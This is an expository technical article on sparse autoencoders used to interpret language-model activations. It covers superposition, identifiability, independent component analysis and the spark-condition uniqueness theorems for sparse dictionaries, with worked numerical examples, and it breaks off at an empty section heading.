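# Sparse autoencoders and the identifiability of concepts: what is lost when the sparse linear mixing model is relaxed

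## Sparse autoencoders and the linear mixing picture

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. For each input, it rewrites that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list learned in training. Researchers name a direction by looking at the inputs on which it has a large weight, and often then treat it as a concept that the larger network uses. That last step needs an argument, because if two quite different lists of directions could account for the same activity equally well, finding one of them is weak evidence about the network. Statisticians call this the question of identifiability, which asks whether the data allow only one explanation from a stated set of candidates.

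### Activations and neurons

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a list of numbers. For a language model, the input at any moment is a token (a word or piece of a word) together with the text before it. The list at one chosen layer is called the activation. It is a point z in p-dimensional space, where p is the length of the list. In many layers, each coordinate of z is the output of one neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small language model in which the layer of interest has p = 512 neurons.

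Reading z one coordinate at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in that small model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in Inception v1, an older vision model, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Rotation alone can make a neuron polysemantic. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with two neurons that each store one concept, then rotate the concept directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, yet the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. In parts of a network, nothing discourages such a rotation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying an invertible matrix to a model's word embeddings (the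 vectors that represent words) and undoing it in the weights that follow leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

The training loss can have the same effect. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features of the text, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

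A different explanation, that the network may represent more concepts than it has neurons, led people to sparse autoencoders. Understanding this explanation requires an account of how an activation could represent a concept.

### Concepts as directions

The usual account, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that each concept has a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Researchers have since decoded many properties from activations with linear classifiers, and have changed what models write by shifting activations along chosen directions.

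Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims that earlier work had often run together. Linear representation is the claim about storage: the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions g₁, g₂ and so on, with weights c₁, c₂ and so on. Linear accessibility is the claim about reading: for each concept i there is a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with z is close to cᵢ. Writing out that inner product shows why the claims differ:

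bᵢ · z = Σⱼ cⱼ (bᵢ · gⱼ)

Every active concept j whose direction is not perpendicular to the probe bᵢ contributes to the reading for concept i, an effect known as interference. A sparse autoencoder's design relies on both claims, since its decoder adds up directions and its encoder is close to a bank of linear probes.

Linearity alone does not determine which directions are concepts. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features, though all four are valid directions. The usual candidate for distinguishing features from mixtures is sparsity, which means that only a few of the concepts a network can represent are present in any given piece of text.

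Sparsity also lets a network represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A p-dimensional space holds at most p mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with p, and the network can use these for the extra concepts. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each concept's strength to within a set tolerance.

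Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small artificial networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues had supplied the features, so they could check the result against a known list. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and they said it was unclear how much would carry over.

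How many concepts can fit in p dimensions depends on how one reads them back. If at most s of d concepts are active at once, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse vectors from few measurements) show that on the order of s log(d/s) dimensions are enough for exact recovery, given well-chosen directions and a nonlinear decoder. Garg and colleagues proved that with linear probes the number of dimensions must grow almost as the square of s, and that s² log d is enough. Either way, d can be exponentially large in p, so superposition is at least arithmetically plausible. But these results assume the concept directions are known, and a researcher with a trained network has to find them.

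### The autoencoder in formulas

A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for the search. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation z into a code a, a list of m numbers that are mostly zero. The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation ẑ. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, and with symbols to suit the present subject, the two halves are

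a = ReLU(W(z − b) + e)

ẑ = Da + b

Here W is an m-by-p matrix, b and e are offset vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The p-by-m matrix D is the dictionary. Its columns are the atoms, and the second formula is a weighted sum of atoms plus a constant. Usually m is much larger than p.

Training adjusts W, D, b and e to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large sample of activations:

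‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, sums the absolute values of the code's entries and so pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meaningful only if the atoms have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could lower it without changing any reconstruction, by doubling every atom and halving every code. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) normalises the atoms for this reason.

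The L1 penalty has a side effect that is easy to compute. Suppose an activation is exactly t times one unit-length atom. The loss for a code with strength a on that atom is (t − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = t − λ/2 (for t above λ/2), so the strength comes out too low by λ/2 even though the atom is exactly right. Gao and colleagues avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and using

a = TopK(W(z − b))

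where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Sparsity is then a hard limit built into the encoder, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Other variants exist. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, list among them Gated autoencoders, which separate the choice of active atoms from the estimate of their strengths, JumpReLU, which learns activation thresholds, and BatchTopK, which spreads one budget of active atoms over a whole batch of inputs.

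Gradient descent finds the atoms and the encoder weights, while people choose the number of atoms m, the degree of sparsity (through λ or k), the layer and the text. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the same 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 atoms, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4. None of these figures is an estimate of how many concepts a network has. Some atoms also stop activating during training, so m does not fix the number in use. This happened to up to 90 per cent of atoms in the runs where Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, and to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary.

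As k approaches p, reconstruction becomes trivial, since any p linearly independent atoms can reproduce any activation exactly. A very small k forces the encoder to leave out information unless the dictionary is huge. Researchers choose a value between these extremes, mostly by weighing sparsity against reconstruction error, and the resulting atoms can be very easy to label. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the 512-neuron work for general readers, mentions atoms for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements.

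### Where the activations might come from

One can run the procedure described above on any collection of vectors. The reason to expect it to find concepts is a separate assumption about how the activations arose. At the start of their method, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation is a sparse linear combination of unknown vectors, the "ground truth network features", and they look for a dictionary in which every one of those vectors has a close match.

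Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, put the story in the form of a statistical model. For each input, an unobserved process draws a concept vector c with d entries, one strength per concept, of which at most s are non-zero. Such a vector is s-sparse. A fixed mixing matrix G then turns concepts into the activation:

z = Gc

Column i of G is the direction of concept i, as in the linear representation hypothesis. The number of concepts d exceeds the number of dimensions p, so the concepts are in superposition.

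| Symbol | Meaning | Can a researcher observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| z | the activation, a vector of p numbers | yes |
| p | the number of dimensions of the activation | yes |
| c | the concept vector, with d strengths | no |
| d | the number of concepts, larger than p | no |
| s | the most concepts that are non-zero for one input | no |
| G | the p-by-d mixing matrix, one column per concept | no |

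The smallest interesting case has p = 2 and d = 3. Let the columns of G be three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another, g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and g₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). Let one concept be active at a time, so s = 1, with a strength that may be positive or negative. Every activation is then a multiple of g₁, g₂ or g₃, and a plot of the data shows three lines crossing at the origin. The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them, so neither neuron alone can identify which concept is active. But the directions of the lines determine the columns of G up to order, length and sign.

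A sparse autoencoder can do the same. If the strengths are never negative, three atoms equal to the columns of G are enough. For z = t g₁, the inner products of z with the three atoms are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves the correct code. Shi and colleagues give this calculation for exactly this arrangement. If strengths can be negative, the dictionary needs six atoms, one for each half-line, because ReLU does not allow negative entries in the code. TopK with k = 1 then always selects the right atom. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs of opposite atoms.

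The example depends heavily on s = 1. The three directions sum to zero, so an input with all three concepts active at equal strength gives the same activation as an input with none, and no decoder can distinguish the two.

### From the fit to the picture

The formulas ẑ = Da + b and z = Gc look so alike that it is tempting to take the first as an estimate of the second, and there is a version of the generative picture from which the training loss follows. Squires and Ravikumar, building on earlier work, add Gaussian noise of variance v to Gc and let each concept strength follow a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell curve whose density falls off as exp(−α|cᵢ|). The most probable concept vector for a given z is then the one that minimises

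‖z − Gc‖²/(2v) + α‖c‖₁

Multiplying by 2v gives the earlier L1 loss, with λ = 2vα. The connection to the s-sparse model is only partial, because a strength drawn from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero. The assumptions that yield the loss therefore make all d concepts active on every input.

More importantly, the loss can be small when the picture is false. Suppose the data points are scattered evenly over a disc instead of lying on three lines, so that no direction is special and there are no concepts to find. An autoencoder with 360 atoms, one degree apart, and k = 1 still does very well on sparsity and reconstruction, the two measures that training uses. Every code has a single non-zero entry, and some atom is always within half a degree of a data point's direction, so the reconstruction error is at most 0.9 per cent of the point's length. Gao and colleagues observe more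 generally that a wide enough dictionary with k = 1 can reconstruct anything, and that its atoms carry no structure at all.

Practitioners differ in how much of the generative model they accept. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of something real. Nelson and colleagues do not assume that atoms mean anything and treat the autoencoder as a statistical estimator whose reliability can be studied. Squires and Ravikumar prove that concepts are unique up to order and scale, but for a narrower model that also restricts how the columns of G may depend on one another and how concepts may combine. Ordinary training imposes neither restriction. If one can fit a sparse autoencoder without assuming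 that z = Gc, under what conditions can one read its atoms as the columns of G?

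## What it means for concepts to be identifiable

Before we ask when atoms match the columns of G, we need to state exactly what it would take for the activations to determine those columns. Squires and Ravikumar do this for any model that combines a distribution over concept vectors with a mixing rule, linear or not, to produce a distribution of activations.

### The definition

Identifiability is defined for a model M relative to a model class and a symmetry. A model is a pair of a concept distribution and a mixing rule, and the model class is the set of all such pairs that the analysis allows. The symmetry is a specified way in which two models may differ and still count as the same. M is identifiable in the class, up to the symmetry, if every model in the class that produces the same activation distribution as M differs from M only by the symmetry. The class is identifiable if every model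 in it is identifiable.

So it makes little sense to ask whether a network's concepts are identifiable without naming a class and a symmetry. Changing either can change the answer, even for the same network.

The definition also compares whole distributions rather than samples, which amounts to assuming unlimited data. Collecting more activations therefore cannot help if a model is not identifiable. Even when a model is identifiable, a finite sample may be too small, or an algorithm may miss the answer. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, points out that most algorithms in that field start from a random point and improve by local steps, so they can get stuck in a bad solution even with perfect data.

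### Order and scale

Every linear model leaves some ambiguity. In the notation used here, the identity that Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, starts from is

Gc = (GPΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹c)

where P is a permutation matrix and Λ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. The right-hand side is another linear model with exactly the same activations. P reorders the columns of G and the concept strengths together. Λ rescales each column and compensates in the strength, for example by doubling a direction and halving its strength, or by reversing the sign of both.

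So the 7 in "concept 7" is an arbitrary label, and a strength of 3 means nothing until someone fixes the length of the columns. Reordering or rescaling the concepts doesn't change which inputs each one is active on, because a zero strength stays zero. Analysts therefore usually accept ambiguity in order and scale as harmless and ask whether any other ambiguity remains.

### Gaussian concepts can be rotated

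The standard example of a worse ambiguity needs only two concepts. Let their directions be g₁ and g₂, and let their strengths c₁ and c₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

c₁′ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and c₂′ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2

Multiplying out confirms that

c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ = c₁′(g₁ + g₂)/√2 + c₂′(g₁ − g₂)/√2

The new strengths also have mean 0 and variance 1. They are uncorrelated and, because they are jointly Gaussian, independent. The new model therefore meets every condition that the old one met and produces the same activations. If g₁ stands for "cat" and g₂ for "car", the new model's basic concepts are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which Elhage and colleagues considered mixtures.

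The same is true for any other angle. For every orthogonal matrix R (a rotation or reflection), Rc has the same distribution as c. Since Gc = (GRᵀ)(Rc), G and GRᵀ both produce Gaussian activations with covariance GGᵀ, so nobody can tell them apart from the activations. A larger sample improves the estimate of GGᵀ but adds no information about R.

The Gaussian model becomes identifiable if we also count models that differ by a rotation as the same, but this doesn't help someone who wants to name individual directions.

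### The same edit with two results

The ambiguity matters when someone acts on a concept. Researchers who steer a model or try to remove knowledge from it often edit a concept's strength. Squires and Ravikumar describe such an edit in three steps: extract the concept vector from the activation, change it, and convert it back into an activation. The first and last steps differ between two models with different concepts.

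Suppose "cat" and "car" are concepts 7 and 8, and one activation is z = 3g₇ + g₈, with every other concept at zero. Setting concept 7 to zero leaves g₈, which removes the cat component and keeps the car component unchanged. In the rotated model, concept 7 has the direction (g₇ + g₈)/√2 and concept 8 the direction (g₇ − g₈)/√2, so the same activation has strengths 4/√2 and 2/√2. Setting concept 7 to zero now leaves g₇ − g₈, which reduces the cat component from 3 to 1 and reverses the sign of the car component. Both models fit the activation distribution perfectly, so we can't use quality of fit to choose between the two edits.

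If the models differ only in the order and scale of their concepts, this problem is easy to solve. Once we match the concepts by direction and convert the units, the two edits agree.

### Repairing the failure

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as the recordings of several microphones that each pick up several sources. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented it as an extension of principal component analysis, which makes components uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. The basic ICA model assumes independent concepts, a square invertible mixing matrix and at most one Gaussian concept. Comon proved that these assumptions rule out the rotations and make the mixing matrix unique up to the order and scale of its columns.

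A two-concept example shows why non-Gaussian concepts help with identifiability. Let c₁ and c₂ be independent and uniform on an interval around zero. The activations then fill a parallelogram whose edges run parallel to g₁ and g₂. The rotated strengths c₁′ and c₂′ are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when c₁ + c₂ takes its largest value, c₁ and c₂ are both at their maximum and c₁ − c₂ must be zero. The rotated model therefore violates the independence condition and is not in the class.

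Squires and Ravikumar's general proof uses the same idea. It starts with two models in the class that produce the same activations, with all variances fixed at 1.

1. Since both mixing matrices are invertible, the concept vectors are related by c′ = Tc for some matrix T. The unit variances and the independence give TTᵀ = I, so T is orthogonal.
2. If T does more than reorder concepts and flip signs, at least two of its columns have two or more non-zero entries. Each of these columns belongs to an old concept that contributes to at least two new ones.
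3. By a theorem of Darmois, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. At least two old concepts would then have to be Gaussian, which the class forbids.

The condition also gives algorithms something to search for. Excess kurtosis is a statistic based on fourth powers that equals zero for a Gaussian. For independent concepts with variance 1 and weights w of unit length, Forré derives

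kurt(Σ wᵢcᵢ) = Σ wᵢ⁴ kurt(cᵢ)

A uniform concept has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. An equal mixture of two such concepts has 2 × ¼ × (−1.2) = −0.6, so the directions with the most extreme kurtosis are the concepts. With Gaussian concepts, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, so searching for extreme values can't identify them.

Concepts can be identifiable even when this search fails. Forré mentions a variable that is zero two-thirds of the time and otherwise equals a or −a with equal probability. It is far from Gaussian, yet its excess kurtosis is zero. If all concepts had this distribution, Comon's theorem would still hold, but an algorithm that relied on kurtosis alone would fail.

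For language models, ICA is useful mainly as a comparison. Its basic form does not allow superposition, and it assumes that concepts are independent, which is doubtful in text, where topic and style are correlated. The uniqueness theorem for sparse concepts does not assume independence.

### One model in several classes

The uniform concepts above are identifiable if the class contains only linear mixing rules. If it also allows nonlinear ones, rotations make the concepts unidentifiable again, by a construction that *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) recounts. We can transform each uniform concept into a Gaussian one, rotate, and transform back. The results are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the original concepts. A suitable nonlinear mixing rule turns them into the same activations as before, so the larger class contains rivals to the true model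 even though the true model hasn't changed.

Restricting the model class can also make an unidentifiable model identifiable. The same paper observes that rotating Gaussian concepts leaves their distribution unchanged but can change the number of non-zero entries in the mixing matrix. If G is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, it has two non-zero entries, and a rotation by any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees produces four. In a class that allows only one non-zero entry per column, the Gaussian model becomes identifiable up to order and scale. But this is a strong restriction here because it requires each concept to be stored in a single neuron, which polysemantic neurons give reason to doubt.

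Richer data can also make concepts identifiable. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) allow almost any nonlinear mixing, provided it is injective and differentiable. They assume that the researcher has one general dataset and several others, each filtered for a chosen concept, such as images of dark red objects. They identify only the chosen concepts, and only up to a linear change of coordinates. Under further conditions, n + 2 datasets are enough to identify n elementary concepts. But the researcher has to choose the concepts in advance, whereas people use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody has listed.

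### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of sparse autoencoders use "unique", "stable", "true" and "interpretable" for several different properties.

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unique codes | Given the dictionary, only one permitted code reproduces each activation |
| Unique dictionary | Only one dictionary in the class, up to order and scale, can produce the activation distribution |
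| Statistical identifiability | All perfectly trained runs arrive at the same result, up to the symmetry |
| Structural identifiability | All perfectly trained runs arrive at the concepts that generated the data, up to the symmetry |
| Interpretability | People can tell what an atom stands for |

The terms "statistical" and "structural" come from Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They consider all parameter settings that minimise the expected loss and allow an error tolerance ε. Structural identifiability is the stronger of the two. If two runs are each within ε of the truth, they are within 2ε of each other after reordering and sign changes. A gap larger than 2ε therefore proves that at least one run is wrong by more than ε, but two runs can agree closely and both be wrong. As Nelson and colleagues note in *Toward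 Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, only agreement between runs can be measured on a real network, because the true concepts are unknown.

In the Gaussian example, the activations do not determine the dictionary G. Once an invertible G is given, though, the only possible code is c = G⁻¹z.

The directions can also be identifiable when the codes are not. This happens with the same three directions in the plane at 120 degrees if all three concepts are active on every input, with independent strengths from a Laplace distribution. Forré proves that if two linear models with independent concepts produce the same distribution, every column for a non-Gaussian concept in one model is a multiple of a column in the other. The result holds even with more concepts than dimensions. Here no concept is Gaussian, so the three directions are unique among models with independent, non-Gaussian concepts. The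 codes are not unique, because adding the same number to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged.

Sparse autoencoders from different training runs can learn different dictionaries even when the activations determine a unique one. Nelson and colleagues built artificial 768-dimensional activations as sparse combinations of 4,096 random directions. By the spark theorem, such activations determine the dictionary if the combinations are sparse enough. Yet matched atoms from different runs of a standard TopK autoencoder had an average cosine similarity of only 0.606. A modified autoencoder with a more powerful encoder reached 0.999 on the same kind of data, so the disagreement came from the standard autoencoder, not from ambiguity in the activations.

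Principal component analysis can give the same answer on every run and still miss the concepts. Suppose two concepts have directions g₁ and g₂, which are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and their strengths are independent with equal variance. The covariance is then proportional to GGᵀ, whose eigenvectors are g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. With enough data, every run returns these sum and difference directions. Principal components are always perpendicular, so the method cannot recover both g₁ and g₂.

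Recovering the true concepts doesn't necessarily make them interpretable. The 4,096 directions in the artificial data were random vectors, so a method that found all of them would have recovered the true concepts, but none would have a meaning to label. Conversely, on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, Nelson and colleagues found that the standard TopK autoencoder scored highest at detecting concepts chosen in advance, although other variants gave more repeatable dictionaries. The margin was tiny (0.909 against 0.906 to 0.908), so the result is better evidence that repeatability didn't improve detection than that it made detection worse.

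### When the true model is outside the class

All of these guarantees concern models that reproduce the activation distribution exactly. If no model in the class does so, the class is misspecified and the guarantees apply to none of its models. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues trace the assumption that the class contains such a model to the econometricians Koopmans and Reiersøl. In 1950, they took for granted that a model contained the true structure and asked whether any other structure in it could generate the same distribution.

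ICA is misspecified for points scattered evenly over a disc, because no linear change of coordinates makes the coordinates independent. Coordinates along any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated, but a point near the edge in one direction must be near zero in the other. Comon's theorem therefore does not apply to the disc. An ICA program would still return two axes, but every direction has the same kurtosis, so the choice would depend on the sample and the starting point.

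A misspecified model can also give stable results. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. If y = x² and x is uniform between 0 and 1, everyone who fits a line to enough data will arrive at y = x − 1/6. The slope and intercept are statistically identifiable, but they describe the nearest straight line, since the true relation has no slope or intercept to recover. By analogy, a sparse autoencoder that gives the same atoms every time may have found the best sparse linear approximation to activations that arose in some other way.

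Identifiability theory has barely addressed how good such an approximation is or what its parts correspond to. Squires and Ravikumar list misspecified classes among the open problems. But Hyvärinen reports that, in practice, ICA often estimates the decomposition well even when the components are far from independent, and he suggests that components which recur across separate datasets probably correspond to something real. Checking for recurrence can expose axes chosen by accident, as on the disc, but it would not expose the error in the 60-degree example. There, g₁ + g₂ recurs in every dataset and is real in the sense that it is the direction of greatest variance, but it is not one of the two concepts that generated the data.

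## The model that carries a guarantee: sparse concepts, linear mixing and the spark condition

Sparse concepts in superposition have a uniqueness theorem of their own. Squires and Ravikumar state it for a model class with three conditions:

1. The concept vector c is s-sparse. Every combination of up to s concepts occurs with positive probability, and within each combination the strengths vary freely.
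2. The mixing is linear and exact, so z = Gc with no noise.
3. The spark of G is greater than 2s, which means that any 2s columns of G are linearly independent.

The theorem is that this class is identifiable up to order and scale. It holds even if the strengths are Gaussian.

Sparsity rules out the rotation of "cat" and "car" into "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Suppose s = 2, so that at most two concepts can be active on any input, and "cat" and "Hebrew" are active on one input. In the rotated model, the same input has three active concepts: "cat plus car", "cat minus car" and "Hebrew". The rotated model is therefore not in the class.

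The argument works only if such inputs occur, which is why the second half of condition 1, support richness, requires enough different combinations of concepts to occur, each with varied strengths. Squires and Ravikumar impose an extreme form of it. They take the ordinary k-dimensional volume on every support of size k, add these up for all k from 0 to s, and require the concept distribution to give probability zero to exactly the sets whose total volume is zero. Every support must therefore occur, including the empty one, and every region of positive volume on a support must have positive probability. Taken literally, this excludes concepts whose strengths are never negative, but some of the finite-sample theorems below allow them.

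### Spark and its ceiling

A matrix's spark is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, credits the notion to David Donoho and Michael Elad. Spark differs from rank, which is the largest number of linearly independent columns. A matrix can have high rank and low spark, because one small group of dependent columns is enough to make the spark low.

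If two columns are parallel or opposite, the spark is 2, which is too low even for s = 1. The three directions at 120 degrees in the plane have spark 3, since any two are independent and all three sum to zero. They satisfy the condition for s = 1 but not for s = 2.

Any p + 1 vectors in p dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most p + 1. The condition 2s < spark then gives s ≤ p/2. For a layer with 512 neurons, the theorem covers at most 256 simultaneously active concepts, however many concepts there are in total.

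Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that if p ≥ 2s, the p-by-d matrices that violate the spark condition have volume zero in the space of all such matrices. A matrix G with entries drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore satisfies the condition with probability 1.

A trained network's feature directions are not drawn at random, though. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, training sometimes stored features as pairs of opposite directions, which gives a spark of 2. Word vectors approximately satisfy the relation "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen". If the relation were exact and all four vectors were columns of G, the spark would be at most 4, and the condition could hold only for s = 1. An input with "king" and "woman" active at equal strength would then have the same activation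 as one with "man" and "queen" active at that strength. The approximate relation doesn't lower the spark, but it would make those two inputs hard to tell apart when there is noise.

### Why the concepts are unique

Suppose two models in the class, with mixing matrices G and G′, produce the same activation distribution. The proof shows that the models' concepts differ only in order and scale.

1. G is one-to-one on s-sparse vectors. Suppose two s-sparse vectors u and v give the same activation. Then G(u − v) = 0. Since u − v has at most 2s non-zero entries, this equation is a linear relation among at most 2s columns of G. Those columns are independent, so u = v.

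2. A map translates between the two models. By support richness, the activations of the first model fill out all points Gu with u s-sparse, and those of the second fill out all points G′u′ with u′ s-sparse. The distributions are equal, so these two sets are equal too. For each u there is therefore some s-sparse u′ with G′u′ = Gu, and by step 1, applied to G′, there is only one. Let T be the map that takes u to u′. It turns sparse vectors into sparse vectors, and it never sends two of them to the same place.

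3. T is linear on each support. Choose any s concepts. The vectors that are zero outside them form a coordinate subspace, and G turns it into an s-dimensional subspace V of activation space. The second model must cover V with finitely many s-dimensional subspaces, one for each of its supports. A finite number of lines through the origin can't fill a plane, and in the same way a finite number of smaller subspaces can't fill V. So one of the second model's subspaces contains all of V and, having the same dimension, equals it. T thus sends the whole coordinate subspace to another coordinate subspace. On it, T amounts to applying G and then inverting G′, and both operations are linear.

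4. Intersections isolate the single concepts. Take all the coordinate subspaces whose supports include concept i. They have only the axis of concept i in common. Since T is one-to-one, it sends this axis to the intersection of their images. An intersection of coordinate subspaces is again a coordinate subspace, and this one has dimension 1, so it is an axis. Concept i in the first model therefore corresponds to a single concept j in the second, with a fixed scale factor, and the column gᵢ is a multiple of g′ⱼ. Two different concepts can't correspond to the same j. T only reorders and rescales.

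Squires and Ravikumar assert in one sentence that T is linear. The covering argument in step 3 supplies the details. This step also relies most on support richness, because if the activations filled only part of V, they might be divided among several of the second model's subspaces.

### Six directions in four dimensions

Let p = 4, d = 6 and s = 2, and let the columns of G be

g₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), g₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), g₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0), g₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1), g₅ = (1, 1, 1, 1), g₆ = (1, 2, 3, 4)

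Any four of these are independent and any five are dependent, so the spark is 5. Since this is greater than 2s = 4, the theorem applies.

There are fifteen ways to choose two concepts out of six, so the activations lie on fifteen planes through the origin. Two such planes in four-dimensional space usually meet only at the origin. Of the 105 pairs of planes here, 45 involve four different concepts and meet only at the origin. The other 60 pairs share one concept and meet along its line. For example, the plane for concepts 1 and 2 contains the points (a, b, 0, 0), and the plane for concepts 1 and 5 contains the points (a + b, b, b, b). A point on both planes must be a multiple of (1, 0, 0, 0), which is g₁.

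The planes therefore cross along exactly six lines, one for each concept's direction, and each line lies in five of the planes. Someone with unlimited data but no knowledge of G could find the planes and recover the columns of G from their intersections, up to order and scale.

The activation (0, 1, 2, 3) shows what happens when s is above the ceiling. It equals g₆ − g₅, which uses two concepts, and also g₂ + 2g₃ + 3g₄, which uses three. The model allows only the first explanation when s = 2. Raising s to 3 allows both, and we then can't tell from the activation which one is correct.

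### From unique codes to unique dictionaries

The first step of the proof is older than the rest and comes from Donoho and Elad, who showed in 2003 that if a known dictionary can reproduce a vector with fewer than spark/2 atoms, no other code is as sparse. The dictionary does not have to be learned in that setting, so there is only one dictionary and the condition applies to it.

Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, proved that these unique codes can also be recovered approximately from noisy activations. Suppose an activation has s active concepts and noise of length at most ε. The sparsest code that reconstructs it to within δ, where δ is at least ε, is wrong by at most (δ + ε)/σ. Here σ is the smallest factor by which any 2s columns of the dictionary can scale the length of a vector of strengths. In their example of 1,000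 atoms in 500 dimensions with the highest possible spark, their proof covers all codes with up to 250 non-zeros, whereas earlier stability proofs covered codes with up to 11.

The spark condition guarantees only that σ is above zero. With s = 40 and thousands of concepts, 80 dimensions are enough for unique codes in principle, but some group of 80 columns will be so close to dependent that a tiny amount of noise could change the code completely. The restricted isometry property, which limits how much a dictionary can distort the length of sparse vectors, rules out such near-dependence.

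Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, extended uniqueness results from codes to dictionaries. Let N be "d choose s", the number of supports with exactly s concepts. They proved that (s + 1)N samples determine the dictionary, with s + 1 samples on each support. The samples on a support must span all s dimensions of that support, and any s + 1 samples that don't share a support must be independent. The theorem of Squires and Ravikumar is a version of this result for whole distributions.

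The 2006 theorem requires both the dictionary that generated the data and any competing dictionary to have a spark above 2s and codes that spread over all N supports. It therefore leaves open whether a competitor that fails either condition could reproduce the same data. The class of Squires and Ravikumar has the same limitation, because only competitors within the class count.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed these conditions on the competitor, which need only have d columns and reproduce every sample with at most s of them. Their proof uses the pigeonhole principle. In the six-direction example, a competitor has fifteen pairs of atoms. If 30 samples lie on one of the planes, no two on the same line, at least two must use the same pair of competing atoms. Two independent samples determine a plane, so that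 pair spans the same plane as the original two concepts. Repeating this for all fifteen planes takes 450 samples, or sN² in general, and intersecting the planes then gives the directions as before.

Fewer samples suffice if the strengths are random. For a fixed G that satisfies the spark condition, Hillar and Sommer prove that s + 1 samples on each support give a unique dictionary with probability one if the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. That is 45 samples in the example. If the supports are also random, about (s + 1)N/β samples keep the probability of failure below β, which is 900 samples in the example when β is 5 per cent.

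For sparse autoencoders, the removal of conditions on the competitor matters more than the counts, because a learned dictionary is such a competitor and ordinary training does not control its spark. By Hillar and Sommer's theorem, if the network's own mixing matrix G satisfied the spark condition, and the learned dictionary had the right number of atoms and reproduced enough samples exactly, the learned dictionary would equal G up to order and scale and so have the same spark. No theorem in this line of work removes the assumption about G.

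Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16 by 16 pixel patches of photographs to half as many numbers. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. The theorem predicts this result if the patches are sparse combinations of such patterns, since compression changes the mixing matrix but not the concept vectors.

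### How many combinations must occur?

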